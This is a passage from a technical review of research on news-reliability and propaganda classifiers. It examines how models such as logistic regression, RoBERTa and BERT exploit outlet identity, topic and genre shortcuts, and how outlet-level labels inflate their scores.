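|---|---|---|
| "washington", "on monday" | Trusted | House style: news agencies routinely give the place and day |
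| "reportedly", "confirmed" | Satire | Vocabulary: mock news reporting |
| "liberals", "trump" | Hoax | Topic |
| "breaking", "video" | Hoax | Dramatic effect or house style |
| "vaccines", "syria" | Propaganda | Topic |
| "youtube" | Propaganda | Boilerplate, at least in part |
| "truth", "freedom" | Propaganda | Possibly a real persuasion technique |

"Truth" and "freedom" are the most likely to be real signs of propaganda. They fit Miller's category of "glittering generalities", vague words for things that everyone approves of. But a report on press freedom also uses them, and a single-word feature can't separate the two uses. "Vaccines" and "syria" are much less likely to be real signs. Propagandists wrote a lot about both, but so did everyone else, and a classifier that counts the subject itself as evidence of propaganda will flag a health ministry's vaccination schedule.

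The Activist Report was the only propaganda site in the training set, so the list shows how that site differed from the other training outlets. But other sites may cover the same topics. The Natural News, the propaganda outlet in the test set, also wrote a lot about vaccines, so the word would have helped there too. A topic shortcut can therefore work even when the training and test sets share no outlets, and recognising propaganda can't account for all of the F1 of 65 that the classifier still reached on new outlets.

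Rashkin and colleagues also counted words from ready-made lists and compared the average article from the unreliable sites with the average trusted one. Some of the ratios look like evidence of persuasion:

| Type of word | Unreliable compared with trusted |
|---|---|
| Swear words | 7.00 |
| "You" and other second-person pronouns | 6.73 |
| Strongly subjective words | 1.51 |
| Hedges | 1.19 |
| Superlatives | 1.17 |
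| Words about hearing and speaking | 0.50 |
| Numbers | 0.43 |

The largest ratios may reflect house style more than manipulation. News agencies don't swear or address the reader as "you", whereas blogs and satirical sites do both. Exaggeration is closer to what people mean by propaganda, but the ratios for it are small and article length may explain them. Rashkin and colleagues describe the figures as counts per article. In their table of outlets, the unreliable articles averaged about 724 tokens and the trusted ones 541, a ratio of 1.34. If they didn't adjust the counts for length, superlatives and hedges were rarer per word in the unreliable articles.

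### The experiments of Zhou and colleagues

Lists of heavily weighted words show what a classifier could be relying on, but not how much of its score depends on those words. Zhou and colleagues tried to measure this with the 2018 version of NELA, labelling each article reliable or unreliable by its outlet. They balanced the two classes, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

The three classifiers were a logistic regression, trained on words in the titles, and two versions of RoBERTa, a pretrained language model similar to BERT. One version used only the title, and the other used the title and the article, up to 512 tokens.

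Each model was given three tests. The first used a random split, and the second used an outlet-disjoint split, repeated five times with different divisions of the outlets. The third used the random split again, but with the labels shuffled among the outlets. All the articles from an outlet still shared a label, but the label no longer had anything to do with reliability, so a model could do well only by learning which outlet had which label.

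| Model and input | Random split | New outlets (standard deviation) | Shuffled outlet labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, title | 77.45% | 67.18% (4.13) | 66.29% |
| RoBERTa, title | 85.22% | 70.40% (4.28) | 74.37% |
| RoBERTa, title and article | 96.94% | 80.36% (11.91) | 95.04% |

The model that read whole articles lost 16.6 points on new outlets but only 1.9 when the labels became meaningless. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models were "bypassing the real task" and just memorising site identities.

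Each model also classified whole outlets by majority vote over their articles. This raised accuracy on new outlets to 87.83% for RoBERTa with titles and 85.14% with full articles, so the extra text no longer helped. Always guessing the more common class would score 69.29%, because the classes were balanced by number of articles, not outlets. Voting was less reliable for outlets with fewer than 100 articles, which is a problem for judging a newly founded site. Voting also misclassified some outlets with more than 1,000 articles.

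The full-article model's accuracy ranged from below 60% to above 90% across the five divisions. With so few runs, a rough 95% confidence interval for the average goes from about 66% to 95%. That leaves little doubt that accuracy drops on new outlets, but the size of the drop is very uncertain.

### What the shuffled labels can show

RoBERTa's score of 95.04% with shuffled labels shows that it can memorise which outlets have which label, given text from those outlets. A model trained on shuffled labels can only succeed this way, but one trained on real labels could in principle use signs of unreliable writing instead. The score therefore doesn't show whether RoBERTa memorised outlets when the labels were real.

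Researchers who study the internal workings of language models have run into the same problem. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested probes, small classifiers that try to read a property such as a word's part of speech from a model's internal representation. They created a control task by giving each word a random but fixed part of speech, so that a probe could succeed only by memorising words. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control. A linear probe scored 97.2 on the real task and 71.2 on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A more complex probe scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5. They conclude that the complex probe's high score isn't good evidence about the representation, but they don't infer that the probe had memorised its answers to the real task.

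The same subtraction gives 1.9 points for RoBERTa with full articles, 10.9 for RoBERTa with titles and 11.2 for logistic regression. So the 96.94% is almost no evidence that RoBERTa had learned to recognise unreliable news. The larger differences for titles mean that outlets are harder to identify from titles, but they don't prove that the title models had learned anything about reliability, because real labels tend to group similar outlets together. If celebrity sites mostly have one label and business papers the other, a model can learn two topics, which is easier than memorising an arbitrary list of a hundred outlets.

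*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) also objects to control tasks themselves, arguing that the best model for such a task is a pure memoriser and that the task may look little like natural language. This is another reason to read the 95.04% as a measure of what RoBERTa can memorise, and to use other evidence to judge what it did with the real labels.

The evidence that RoBERTa relied on outlets under real labels must come from its drop in accuracy on new outlets. Learning footers and house styles would explain that drop, but a model that had learned real persuasion techniques could lose accuracy too. In the worked example, the loaded-language rule stays at 70% accuracy only because the new outlets use loaded language at the same rates as the old ones. If the new flagged outlet used loaded language in 40% of its articles, the rule's accuracy would fall to 60%, even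 though the rule does not use the outlet's identity.

Recognising outlets also can't be the whole explanation, since 80.36% on outlets the model had never seen is well above chance. The model may have learned real signs of unreliable writing, or shortcuts that several outlets share, such as topic. The pattern of errors suggests shortcuts, because correct predictions tended to go with words about sport and mistakes with words about politics. Zhou and colleagues observe that there is more incentive to interfere with political news. Unreliable sites may also rarely cover sport, which would make it easy to label a match report reliable without judging how it is written.

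The three tests make it likely that much of the 96.94% came from recognising outlets, but they don't justify the claim that the models were only memorising them.

### Similar outlets and later months

Zhou and colleagues suspected that the results on new outlets varied so much because some of the new outlets resembled training outlets and others didn't. For each new outlet $s$ with at least 100 articles, they computed the ratio

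$$\text{similarity}(s) = \frac{\text{distance from } s \text{ to the nearest training outlet with the opposite label}}{\text{distance from } s \text{ to the nearest training outlet with the same label}}$$

A ratio above 1 means the outlet's closest match among the training outlets has the same label. With Euclidean distance, the ratio averaged 11.59 for the ten outlets that RoBERTa classified best and 5.79 for the ten it classified worst. Three other distance measures gave the same pattern.

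This supports their suspicion less than it seems to. The distances come from the same representations of the articles that RoBERTa uses to classify them. If RoBERTa classifies an outlet as unreliable, it will tend to place that outlet's articles near those of unreliable training outlets, even if a reader would see no resemblance. The ratio therefore partly restates the model's classifications. Oddly, the ten worst outlets averaged 5.79, which means that they too were closer to outlets with their own label. A few very large ratios could have pulled up the average. Preliminary attempts to train a model directly on these distances brought no significant improvement.

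Scores might also be inflated because news stories come in bursts. Within two days in October 2018, more than 60 sources in NELA published over 100 articles about the trade deal between the US, Canada and Mexico. A model trained on some of these articles might recognise the others by the event. To check for this, Zhou and colleagues trained models on 2018 articles and tested them on articles from each month of 2019. They found no clear relation between accuracy and the time separating the training and test articles.

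Later results are mostly consistent with this. Verma trained on earlier ISOT articles and tested on later ones, and average precision fell only slightly, from 99.95 to 99.64. *Yesterday's News* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2024) used NELA articles from 2017 to 2022 and measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification. A model trained on 2020 articles scored 0.47 on both 2020 and 2021 articles, and 0.45 on 2022 articles. Performance dropped more over longer gaps, but the mix of outlets had also changed by then.

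A classifier that recognises outlets can still perform well on later articles, because outlets keep their footers, house styles and favourite subjects for years. Splitting a corpus by date tests whether the classifier has memorised events, but doesn't rule out these shortcuts.

### A direct test of outlet recognition

Verhoeven and colleagues also tested how well a model could identify the outlet. To make this harder, they removed duplicates and masked web addresses, Twitter handles and outlets' references to themselves in a corpus of 4.2 million articles from 488 outlets. Some clues remained, including characteristic bylines and donation requests. They then trained two models of the same kind, one to predict the outlet's reliability label and the other to name the outlet. The first reached an MCC of 0.46. The second reached only 0.18 and succeeded mainly with the most prolific outlets. They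 conclude that recognising outlets "cannot entirely explain" how well the model predicts the labels.

That conclusion seems right if recognition means naming the exact outlet, but a model can exploit outlet identity without telling hundreds of outlets apart. It only has to sort them into two groups, so it still gets the label right if it confuses one flagged outlet with another. Verhoeven and colleagues also kept most of the model's weights fixed during training, which probably limited how much it could memorise. Baly and colleagues had more success getting BERT to identify the outlet from among 73.

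Another of their experiments suggests that a classifier relies more on recognising outlets when it is trained on fewer of them. In their standard test, the MCC was about 0.10 lower on new outlets than on outlets from the training set. When they trained on only the most prolific outlet in each Media Bias/Fact Check category, which still left hundreds of thousands of articles, the gap grew to 0.5 on average. It shrank again as they added a second and a third outlet per category. With so few outlets, a classifier can easily fit the labels by learning to recognise each one, even when it has many articles to train on.

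## What happens on outlets the classifier has never seen

Rashkin and colleagues' four-class classifier had an F1 of 91 on held-back articles from the training outlets and 65 on 3,000 articles from other outlets. Random guessing scored 26 on both sets.

They called the score of 65 promising because it is far above chance. *Interpretable Propaganda Detection in News Articles* (2021) describes the same result more critically, as good performance only on outlets the model had seen. The 26-point gap supports the more critical reading, but the 65 is an average over four classes and doesn't show how well the classifier recognised propaganda.

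Each class also had very few outlets to generalise from. The propaganda articles came from the Activist Report in training and The Natural News in testing, so this part of the test measured whether The Natural News's articles look more like the Activist Report's than like news agency copy, satire or hoaxes. A different pair of websites could have given a different result. Some of the overall drop may come from the hoax class, whose two outlets differed greatly in article length.

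### The hypothesis behind Proppy

Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues suspected that word n-grams caused the poor results on new outlets. They argued that these features mostly capture an article's topic and outlet, so features based on writing style and readability should work better. Da San Martino made a stronger claim in *Detecting the use of Propaganda in the News*, a set of slides about the same project, saying that a document's topic and topical vocabulary are irrelevant to whether it is propaganda.

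To test this, they kept Rashkin's type of classifier and changed only the features. With word n-grams, they got F1 scores of 93.77 on familiar outlets and 66.99 on new ones, close enough to the original 91 and 65 to count as a replication. Removing the stray YouTube titles from the data raised the scores to 94.46 and 69.18. They then compared word n-grams with five other families of features.

| Feature family | What it measures |
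|---|---|
| Word n-grams | Runs of one to three words, as in Rashkin's classifier |
| Character n-grams | Runs of three characters |
| Lexicons | Number of words from each of 18 lists, such as swear words, hedges and superlatives |
| Vocabulary richness | Five measures of how varied the wording is |
| Readability | Three formulas for how difficult the text is |
| NELA | About 130 measures of grammar, emotion, bias, morality, complexity and some topics |

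One of the readability formulas is the Gunning fog index, which estimates the years of schooling a reader needs:

$$\text{fog} = 0.4\left(\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 100 \cdot \frac{\text{words of three or more syllables}}{\text{words}}\right)$$

A 100-word passage with five sentences and ten long words has an index of 0.4 × (20 + 10) = 12. The simplest measure of vocabulary richness is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. It tends to fall as an article gets longer, so it too is partly a measure of length.

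The NELA features are a toolkit for describing news texts, separate from the NELA article collections. They cover topic as well as style. One of the six groups, called "topic-specific", counts words about subjects such as work, home, leisure and biological processes.

### Four classes

The first experiment repeated Rashkin's four-class task on TSHP-17, using one feature family at a time.

| Features | F1, familiar outlets | F1, new outlets | Drop |
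|---|---|---|---|
| Word n-grams | 94.46 | 69.18 | 25.28 |
| Character n-grams | 97.15 | 63.98 | 33.17 |
| NELA | 87.07 | 63.81 | 23.26 |
| Lexicons | 59.17 | 47.48 | 11.69 |
| Vocabulary richness | 47.63 | 31.35 | 16.28 |
| Readability | 35.17 | 26.19 | 8.98 |

The results on new outlets went against the hypothesis. Word n-grams did best, and character n-grams, which did best on familiar outlets, had the largest drop. Readability had the smallest drop, but only because its score was already close to the 25 or so that guessing would get with four equally common classes.

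Combining the families showed the same pattern. All six together scored 65.35 on new outlets. Removing the character n-grams raised this to 69.56, the best result of the experiment, while removing the word n-grams raised it only to 67.13.

The result for character n-grams isn't surprising, since features that distinguish authors well should also distinguish outlets well. Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues acknowledged that every feature family scored below word n-grams here, and concluded that all of the features reflected the outlet more than the four classes. They attributed this partly to the small number of outlets, then moved on to a two-class task and their own corpus, QProp.

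### Two classes

For the two-class task, they merged trusted news, satire and hoaxes into a single "not propaganda" class. The last row of the table below, which is not from their paper, gives the F1 score of a program that flags every article. That score depends only on how common propaganda is in the test set.

| Features | TSHP-17, familiar outlets | TSHP-17, new outlets | QProp, familiar outlets |
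|---|---|---|---|
| Word n-grams | 90.76 | 50.68 | 75.55 |
| Character n-grams | 96.22 | 52.51 | 82.13 |
| NELA | 82.27 | 64.00 | 50.98 |
| Lexicons | 68.74 | 61.54 | 44.87 |
| Vocabulary richness | 55.62 | 54.29 | 29.72 |
| Readability | 40.16 | 45.68 | 21.50 |
| Flagging every article | 35.6 | 40.0 | 20.2 |

On familiar outlets, character n-grams beat word n-grams by 5 to 7 points. This gap doesn't help decide between style and topic, because a classifier that was better at recognising outlets would also score higher on a random split.

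On the new outlets of TSHP-17, the score drops 40 points for classifiers using word n-grams and 44 for those using character n-grams. Both score only 11 to 13 points above a program that flags everything. So classifiers with the same kind of features are much worse at telling propaganda from everything else on new outlets than Rashkin's four-class average of 65 suggests.

NELA and the lexicons do considerably better, which is the best support for the hypothesis on this corpus. Both use broad counts rather than specific strings. A count of superlatives can work on a new site that uses different superlatives, but the 2-gram "the greatest" helps only if the new site also uses that phrase.

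Some of the combinations give odd results, though. Word and character n-grams together reach an F1 of 63.66, at least 11 points more than either alone. Character n-grams with NELA reach 53.66, but adding the lexicons and vocabulary richness raises that to 63.47. One possible reason is that F1 depends on how many articles cross the 0.5 threshold. If many articles have scores close to 0.5, a small change to the features can move hundreds of them across the threshold without making the classifier much better at telling the classes apart.

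Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues report that character n-grams, vocabulary richness and NELA were all significantly better than word n-grams on these new outlets. They used McNemar's test, which takes the articles that one classifier gets right and the other gets wrong, and checks whether the imbalance could be due to chance. The test treats each article as independent evidence, but all 750 propaganda articles in the test set came from The Natural News. A significant result therefore means that the difference would probably hold for more articles from that site, but it provides very little evidence about other propaganda sites.

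### Training on one to five propaganda outlets

QProp records the outlet of each article, so Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues could use it for a more elaborate test of how well each feature family works on new outlets. The procedure was as follows:

1. Divide the outlets into two halves, each with five propaganda outlets and 47 others, and put the two smallest propaganda outlets in the test half.
2. Choose between one and five of the propaganda outlets in the training half and keep all their articles.
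3. Add a random sample of the other training articles, so that propaganda is as rare as in the full corpus.
4. Train a classifier and test it on the whole test half, which never changes.
5. Repeat this for every possible choice of training outlets and average the scores.

There are five ways to choose one outlet out of five, ten ways to choose two, ten to choose three, five to choose four and one to choose all five.

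| Propaganda outlets in training | Word n-grams | Character n-grams | NELA | All features | All except word n-grams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.78 | 35.01 | 38.91 | 10.27 | 35.89 |
| 2 | 11.36 | 50.20 | 44.71 | 26.05 | 52.01 |
| 3 | 23.24 | 57.73 | 45.93 | 38.35 | 59.48 |
| 4 | 34.83 | 62.04 | 46.60 | 46.79 | 63.51 |
| 5 | 44.75 | 64.45 | 47.01 | 53.36 | 65.61 |

Character n-grams do far better here than word n-grams, and the best result comes from using every feature type except word n-grams. Adding word n-grams back lowers the score by 12 points, even with five training outlets. This is good evidence that exact words and phrases mislead a classifier trained on only a few propaganda outlets.

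An F1 of 65.61 is still modest. If precision and recall were equal, the classifier would miss about 1,000 of the 2,935 articles from the flagged outlets and wrongly flag about 1,000 from the others. Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues warn against comparing this score with the 82.89 that a similar set of features reached on the random split, because the training and test sets aren't the same. The classifier tested on new outlets also had about 10,000 fewer training articles, so the difference may not be due only to the new outlets.

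#### Scores below the trivial baseline

Of the 25,716 test articles, 2,935 have the label "propaganda". A program that flags all of them has a precision of 11.4% and a recall of 100%, so its F1 is

$$\frac{2 \times 11.4 \times 100}{11.4 + 100} \approx 20.5$$

With one or two training outlets, word n-grams do worse than this. The classifier must have been flagging almost nothing, or almost nothing correctly. (If all its flags were right, an F1 of 2.78 would mean that it found only 1.4% of the propaganda articles.)

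A classifier that relies on one site's vocabulary would behave like this on a different site, but so would one that needs too much evidence to label any article propaganda. One propaganda outlet supplied 560 training articles on average, against about 4,450 from other outlets, so the classifier starts with a low prior probability of propaganda and needs strong evidence to score an article above 0.5. Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues also left the L2 penalty on large weights at its default strength. In the usual formulation, this penalty has more effect when there are fewer training articles. It probably affects word n-grams the most, because they spread the evidence over a huge number of rare phrases, leaving each with only a small weight.

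So part of the gap between word and character n-grams may come from the threshold and the penalty. A measure of ranking, such as the average precision Verma used, would have helped settle this because it doesn't depend on a threshold. A classifier that ranked the propaganda articles near the top but scored them all at 0.3 would have an F1 of zero and a high average precision.

#### More outlets, or just more articles

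The scores rise with every added outlet, but the experiment can't separate the effect of a wider range of outlets from the effect of more training articles. As outlets were added, the number of propaganda articles in training grew from 560 on average to 2,802.

It would be easy to test whether the variety of outlets matters when the number of articles is held fixed. The smallest training outlet has 115 articles, so one could compare training on 115 articles from a single outlet with training on 23 from each of the five. Variety probably matters, as Verhoeven and colleagues' tests with one to three outlets per category suggest, but those tests involved a different task and a different type of model.

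F1 also depends on which outlet the classifier is trained on. With a single training outlet, the F1 for character n-grams has a standard deviation of 17.88, half the average. Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues suggest that this is because the number of articles varies widely between outlets.

#### Which outlets were in the test

The published article counts fit only one division of the ten propaganda outlets:

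| Half | Outlets | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| Training | frontpagemag.com, lewrockwell.com, vdare.com, remnantnewspaper.com, thewashingtonstandard.com | 2,802 |
| Test | freedomoutpost.com, shtfplan.com, personalliberty.com, breaking911.com, clashdaily.com | 2,935 |

With the two smallest outlets in the test half, only one combination of three others adds up to the right total. So freedomoutpost.com supplied 56% of the propaganda articles in the test, and the three largest outlets together supplied 97%. A classifier that did well on freedomoutpost.com would have a respectable F1 however it did on the other four outlets.

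The standard deviations don't capture this problem because the test outlets stayed the same throughout. They measure how much the score depends on the choice of training outlets, and with four training outlets that variation is small (2.23 for character n-grams). Splitting QProp in several different ways might have produced scores as widely spread as those of Zhou and colleagues.

Dividing the data by outlet also doesn't prevent the same article from appearing in both halves. If a site in the test half had reprinted articles from one in the training half, the classifier would have been trained on some of the test articles.

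### Style or topic

Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues concluded that "style matters more than topic" in writing and detecting propaganda. They also wrote that style and readability features always outperformed word-level features, but their own four-class results contradict this.

The larger problem is that character n-grams capture topic as well as style. The word "syria" contains "syr", "yri" and "ria", and a classifier that gives all three a positive weight has in effect learned the word. The same goes for "vaccines" or a politician's name. Tf-idf weighting makes this more likely because it gives more weight to rarer strings, many of which come from names and technical terms, and less to the common endings and punctuation that best reflect style. The success of character n-grams on QProp could therefore come from style, topic or both.

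NELA is a better test because most of its features don't depend on particular words. It beats word n-grams by 36 points with one training outlet, but by only 2.26 with five. Adding the fifth outlet improved NELA by just 0.41 points and word n-grams by 9.92. If both trends had continued, word n-grams would have overtaken NELA with a sixth outlet. Features that don't depend on particular words therefore seem to have an advantage with very few training outlets, and to lose it as more are added. This finding is narrower than "style matters more than topic", but more useful for deciding how to build a classifier.

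Comparing articles about the same event would directly test the role of topic. Proppy's website already grouped news by event, so most of the tools for this test existed. If a classifier could still separate flagged from unflagged outlets when all of them were writing about the Helsinki meeting, the broad topic couldn't be the reason.

### What the flagged outlets have in common

The test articles were also labeled by outlet, so an F1 of 65.61 means only that articles from freedomoutpost.com and the other unseen flagged outlets resemble articles from the flagged training outlets more than the rest of the corpus. Persuasion techniques could be part of the resemblance, but shared politics, a preference for opinion pieces or a lack of copy editing could produce the same score.

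*A Stylometric Inquiry into Hyperpartisan and Fake News* (Potthast, Kiesel and colleagues, 2018) uses a corpus with both outlet-level and article-level labels. It contains 1,627 articles that nine outlets posted on Facebook over seven working days in September 2016. Three of the outlets are mainstream (ABC News, CNN and Politico), three are on the far left and three are on the far right. Articles get the label "hyperpartisan", meaning extremely one-sided, from their outlet, but their truth labels come from BuzzFeed journalists who checked the facts of each article separately.

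They divided the corpus into three parts, each with one outlet of each orientation, then trained on two parts and tested on the third, so every test outlet was new to the classifier. The style features were n-grams of characters, common function words and parts of speech, along with readability scores and word lists. They dropped any n-gram that occurred in fewer than 10% of the articles, which should remove many of the topical strings that Proppy's character n-grams could include. For comparison, they trained a second classifier on the articles' words as a measure of topic.

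| Task | Label | Style | Words | Flagging every article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan or mainstream | From the outlet | 78 | 74 | 66 |
| False or true (hyperpartisan articles only) | From reading the article | 41 | 44 | 56 |

The figures are F1 scores for the hyperpartisan class and for the false articles. "False" includes articles the journalists rated a mixture of true and false.

Style features generalized to new outlets when each article took its outlet's label, but when articles were labeled individually, the same features did worse than flagging every article. Training separate classifiers for the left and the right raised the F1 only to 46, and Potthast and colleagues concluded that detecting fake news by style does not work.

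This comparison is limited because falsehood may leave no trace in a text, whereas name calling is visible in the words themselves. A made-up quotation, for example, can look just like a real one. A classifier that fails to detect false articles might therefore still detect propaganda techniques. But the failure does show that a classifier can score well on new outlets, when articles are labeled by outlet, without learning anything about individual articles.

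#### Left and right

Potthast and colleagues also found that the two political extremes write alike. When they first tried to separate left, right and mainstream articles, their classifier often mistook left-wing articles for right-wing ones. In this three-way task, classifying by words was slightly more accurate than classifying by style (64% against 60%), so style is not always more accurate here either.

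One test of the resemblance between left-wing and right-wing articles was to train a classifier on only right-wing and mainstream articles, then give it left-wing ones. It labelled 74% of them right-wing when it used style and 68% when it used words. In the reverse test, a classifier trained on only left-wing and mainstream articles labelled 66% of right-wing articles left-wing when it used style and 48% when it used words.

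The other check used unmasking, a method for deciding whether two texts have the same author. It trains a classifier to separate two sets of texts, removes the features that separate them best, and repeats. If the texts are similar, only a few features tell them apart and accuracy falls quickly. Accuracy fell faster for left against right than for either side against the mainstream.

These results make it plausible that propaganda outlets with different aims share a style that a classifier could use on a site it had never seen. But there were only nine outlets, and the three mainstream ones were large professional newsrooms. The style shared by the other six could come from extreme partisanship, or just from being small sites with few editors. Simple differences in layout don't seem to explain it. The mainstream articles were much longer, averaging 692 words against about 400, but a classifier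 that used only paragraphs, quotations and links had an F1 of 59, below the trivial baseline of 66.

#### Opinion pieces

Genre is another likely candidate for what flagged outlets share. *Understanding BERT Performance in Propaganda Analysis* (Hua, 2019) examined a BERT model trained on 451 articles in which annotators had marked persuasion techniques. The model scored well on the test data, but it tended to classify opinion pieces as propaganda and couldn't tell an article that quotes propaganda from one that uses it. Outlet labels can't have caused these errors, because the annotators labeled the articles by reading them. Opinion pieces use more loaded language than news reports do, so a classifier can use genre as a shortcut under either kind of label.

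The shortcut is probably stronger with outlet labels. Faye, Icard and colleagues ran an automatic genre classifier over the two collections used in *Reliable News or Propagandist News?*. It put more than 90% of the articles from propaganda outlets into opinion or satire, and found more than six times as large a share of plain reporting in the mainstream collection. The mix of topics was broadly similar in both. In a corpus like this, a classifier that had learned only to recognise opinion writing could separate most of the articles, and it would keep working on new outlets as long as they had the same mix of genres. It would also flag the opinion pages of a respectable newspaper. (The high-scoring Helsinki article on Proppy's website was an opinion column too.)

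### Newer language models

Proppy's main experiments used only simple classifiers that count features. Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues also tested ELMo, an early language model, but only on outlets that were also in the training set. On QProp, ELMo had an F1 of 66.71 using only an article's title and 64.52 using the title and first two sentences. Word n-grams scored 75.55, but they were taken from the whole article.

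Later models score much higher on familiar outlets, and most published figures cover only those outlets. For example, Faye and colleagues report 99.7% accuracy for RoBERTa. A simple tf-idf classifier reached 98.5% on the same corpus, so the task needed hardly any understanding of language. Faye and colleagues found these figures suspicious and tested whether a classifier could handle new outlets. They used a small model built on fastText, an older method that turns words into lists of numbers. They trained one version on the text alone and a hybrid version that also used information on genre, topic and persuasion techniques.

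| Version | F1, random split | F1, new outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 88.54 | 0.0 |
| Hybrid | 87.5 | 88.37 |

The text-only classifier seems to have learned nothing in either test, and to have switched from flagging every article to flagging none. Its accuracy was 79.45% on the random split and 20.54% on new outlets. If 79.45% of the test articles are propaganda, flagging every article gives the first accuracy and an F1 of 88.5, while flagging none gives the second. These results therefore may not show that text-only classifiers learn the outlet, or that using persuasion techniques fixes the problem.

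The hybrid version's score of 88.37 on new outlets is no better than flagging every article would achieve. Every reported accuracy is a multiple of 1/73, which suggests that the test sets held 73 articles, although 10% of the corpus would be about 420. If so, the hybrid's scores on new outlets are consistent with flagging 71 of the 73. The experiment therefore can't show that adding persuasion techniques helps with new outlets, although the idea is still reasonable.

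Jose and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on 844 individually labeled articles and got an F1 of 98. The articles came from two corpora with different shares of propaganda, so the detector could have scored well partly by recognizing the corpus. The corpus with marked persuasion techniques supplied 350 propaganda articles and 13 others, while QProp supplied 135 and 346. Labeling everything from the first corpus propaganda and everything from QProp not propaganda would be right 82% of the time. The detector did much better than that, so it must have learned more than which corpus an article came from. But a detector trained on article labels still needs to be tested on new outlets.

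Two other collections are a better basis for such a test, because each has more than twice as many propaganda outlets as QProp. Baris Schlicht and colleagues trained BERT to sort articles into six types, including propaganda, and tested it on new outlets in both collections to see whether training it on commonsense questions at the same time helps. The benefit on new outlets differed between the collections. Results improved for four of the six types in the collection from Reddit, but for only one (right-biased news) in NELA 2019.

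New outlets aren't necessarily a problem for language models when the labels don't depend on the outlet. *FrenchNews-7* (2026) describes a classifier that sorts French news into seven sections, such as politics and culture. Most of its labels come from the articles' web addresses, where newspapers often include the section name. Each outlet publishes articles in many sections, so recognising the outlet doesn't help much in predicting the label. The classifier, a French model based on RoBERTa called CamemBERT, had an F1 of about 80 on 2,100 articles from outlets it had never seen. Telling politics from culture is easier than recognising propaganda, so propaganda classifiers shouldn't be expected to match that score. But the result suggests that they do badly on new outlets less because outlets vary than because every article from the same outlet has the same label.

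## Comparison with labels given by people who read the articles

Even when a classifier is tested on outlets that weren't in its training data, most articles with outlet labels can't be used to tell whether it judges the text or the outlet's general character. When a flagged outlet runs a loaded article, or a trusted outlet runs a plain one, the outlet label matches the label a reader would give, so the classifier is scored as correct whichever it judges. The two can be distinguished on plain reports from flagged outlets and loaded articles from trusted ones. Outlet labels are wrong for these articles, so a fair test needs labels for individual articles and enough of these mismatched cases.

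### SemEval-2019 Task 4

In *SemEval-2019 Task 4*, Kiesel, Mestre and colleagues (2019) describe a competition they organised, which tested the same systems against both kinds of label. Teams had to write a program that recognises hyperpartisan news articles, which the organisers defined as ones that ignore opposing views or fiercely attack them.

For the article labels, three crowd workers rated each article from 1 (no hyperpartisan content) to 5 (extreme). The organisers dropped articles with low agreement or an overall rating of "not sure", which left 1,273. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.5 on these remaining articles, so readers often disagree about hyperpartisanship even in the clearer cases. For the outlet labels, the organisers combined lists from BuzzFeed News and Media Bias/Fact Check and collected 754,000 articles from 383 outlets.

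| | Article labels | Outlet labels |
|---|---|---|
| Public articles | 645 | 750,000 |
| Hidden test articles | 628 | 4,000 |

Half the articles in each hidden test set were hyperpartisan, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Neither set shared any outlets with its public counterpart. The organisers ran the software that teams submitted, so the teams couldn't study the test articles beforehand.

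The best of the 42 teams reached 82.2% on article labels, and the best score on outlet labels was 70.6%, from a different team. (Teams named themselves after fictional journalists.)

| Team | Training labels | Accuracy, article labels | Accuracy, outlet labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bertha von Suttner | Article | 82.2% | 64.3% |
| Vernon Fenwick | Article | 82.0% | not entered |
| Sally Smedley | Article | 80.9% | 62.5% |
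| Pistachon (QCRI-MIT) | Outlet | 72.9% | 60.8% |
| Joseph Rouletabille | Outlet | 72.5% | 68.0% |
| Xenophilius Lovegood | Outlet | 67.5% | 66.3% |
| Tintin | Optimised for outlet labels | 65.6% | 70.6% |

Tintin came first on outlet labels and 27th on article labels. The two rankings were almost unrelated across the 28 teams with a score on both tests, with a rank correlation of about 0.04 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). Scores on the outlet labels were therefore almost no help in predicting which system would best match human readers, even though no outlet appeared in both the training and test data.

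Some of this is due to how teams competed. Most concentrated on the article labels, and the published scores are each team's best submission on each test, so a team's two scores may come from different versions of its system. But it's hard to see how that could remove the correlation if both tests measured roughly the same thing.

### How teams used the outlet-labelled articles

The three leading teams trained their classifiers on the 645 public articles that had been labelled individually, although they had more than a thousand times as many labelled by outlet. The winning team tried to include the larger set but found no way to benefit from it. The team Sally Smedley used it only to pick out telling phrases.

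Five teams trained on outlet labels alone, and the best of them came 20th. Three of the five flagged far too many articles as hyperpartisan. Their precision and recall imply that Xenophilius Lovegood flagged about 74% of the test articles, and the other two 83% and 85%, but only half were hyperpartisan. This error could well come from training on labels that mark every article from a partisan outlet as hyperpartisan, but it could also have other causes.

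Kiesel and colleagues had expected the amount of data to outweigh the noise in its labels. It didn't, and they attributed this to outlet labels being wrong for the most informative articles, which are the exceptions at each outlet. A classifier needs those articles to separate the features of hyperpartisan writing from the features of an outlet's style. The researchers concluded that labeling more articles individually might be more worthwhile.

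Drissi, Sandoval and colleagues (2019), in *Harvey Mudd College at SemEval-2019 Task 4*, avoided outlet labels because they feared their model would learn the outlet's partisanship instead of the article's. They first trained their BERT model to fill in missing words in the 600,000 training articles, with the labels removed, and then trained it on most of the 645 articles labelled by people who had read them. It is unclear whether the first step helped. With it, the model classified four more of 129 held-back articles correctly when it read 100 word pieces per article, nine more at 250, and five fewer at 500. The version they submitted scored 77% on the hidden article labels. On articles with outlet labels, the model did not do much better than chance.

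### The QCRI-MIT system

The QCRI-MIT team included three of Proppy's makers, and its system reused Proppy's main idea. Saleh, Baly and colleagues (2019) reasoned in *Team QCRI-MIT at SemEval-2019 Task 4* that hyperpartisan news is a form of propaganda, so features that detect one should detect the other. They submitted a logistic regression on word and character n-grams, which scored 72.9% on article labels and 60.8% on outlet labels.

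The team trained the classifier on 600,000 articles with outlet labels. They used the 645 article labels from human readers only to choose settings, such as how many n-grams to keep. The classifier still scored 12 points higher on the article labels than on the outlet labels.

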